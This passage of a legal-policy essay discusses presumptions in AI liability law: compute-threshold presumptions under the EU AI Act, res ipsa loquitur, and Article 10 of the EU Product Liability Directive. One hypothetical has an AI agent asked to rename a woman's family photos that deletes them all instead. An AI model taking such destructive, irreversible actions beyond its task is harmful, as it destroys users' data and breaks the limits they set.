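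The European procedure may make matters worse for careful developers who resent being treated like careless ones. Suppose one company trains an excellent model efficiently and protects it with the best available safeguards, while a startup wastes its compute on a weak model and adds no safeguards. Only the startup has a good case for exemption. This makes sense if the purpose is to identify capable models, but it means that rebuttal has little to do with culpability. The careful company does get some benefit, because its existing safeguards count toward its duty to mitigate risks. A regulator could also reward care directly, for example by inspecting companies less often if they have good records.

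A right of rebuttal only partly corrects a presumption that covers too many developers. It would be most valuable in a law with severe consequences, such as a ban on release, because a mistake would then hurt a harmless developer far more than a hearing would. When the only duty is to publish a report, preparing a rebuttal could easily cost more than complying, and a higher threshold would help more.

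### Presumptions triggered by an event

A presumption can also depend on something that went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. The man couldn't show what the workers had done, but the court allowed his claim because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan's proposal works the same way, since it would let a victim's case reach a jury on the basis of a model's crime-like malfunction. The more demanding version of the proposal adopts Morgan's view of presumptions.

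The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems. It makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 tells courts to presume a defect in these situations:

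- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction causes the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

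Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to rename her family photos and it deletes them all. The directive covers the loss of personal data, and a court would probably regard the deletion as an obvious malfunction. The developer could still win by producing a log that shows she told the agent to delete them. Requiring this evidence is fair because the developer holds the log and the request concerns one incident rather than everything the model might do.

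Presumptions of this kind avoid most of what critics dislike about compute thresholds. They never apply to a harmless model, and the burden shifts only after there is an event to investigate. They also treat large and small models alike, with one possible exception. If courts decide that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties count as mandatory safety rules, a developer that breaches one of those duties for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could face a presumption of defect that the developer of a smaller model would not.

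These rules have a weakness, which is that they apply only after someone has been harmed. The directive also excludes many of the losses that a powerful model might cause. Only individuals can claim under it, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped Hugging Face recover its losses from the 2026 breach. Ramakrishnan's rule might have.

The startup with the wasteful model could still face a presumption of defect if its model malfunctioned and injured someone, even after persuading the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. A developer that used 50 times the threshold compute would have to test its model from the start, but would not face that presumption unless something went wrong.
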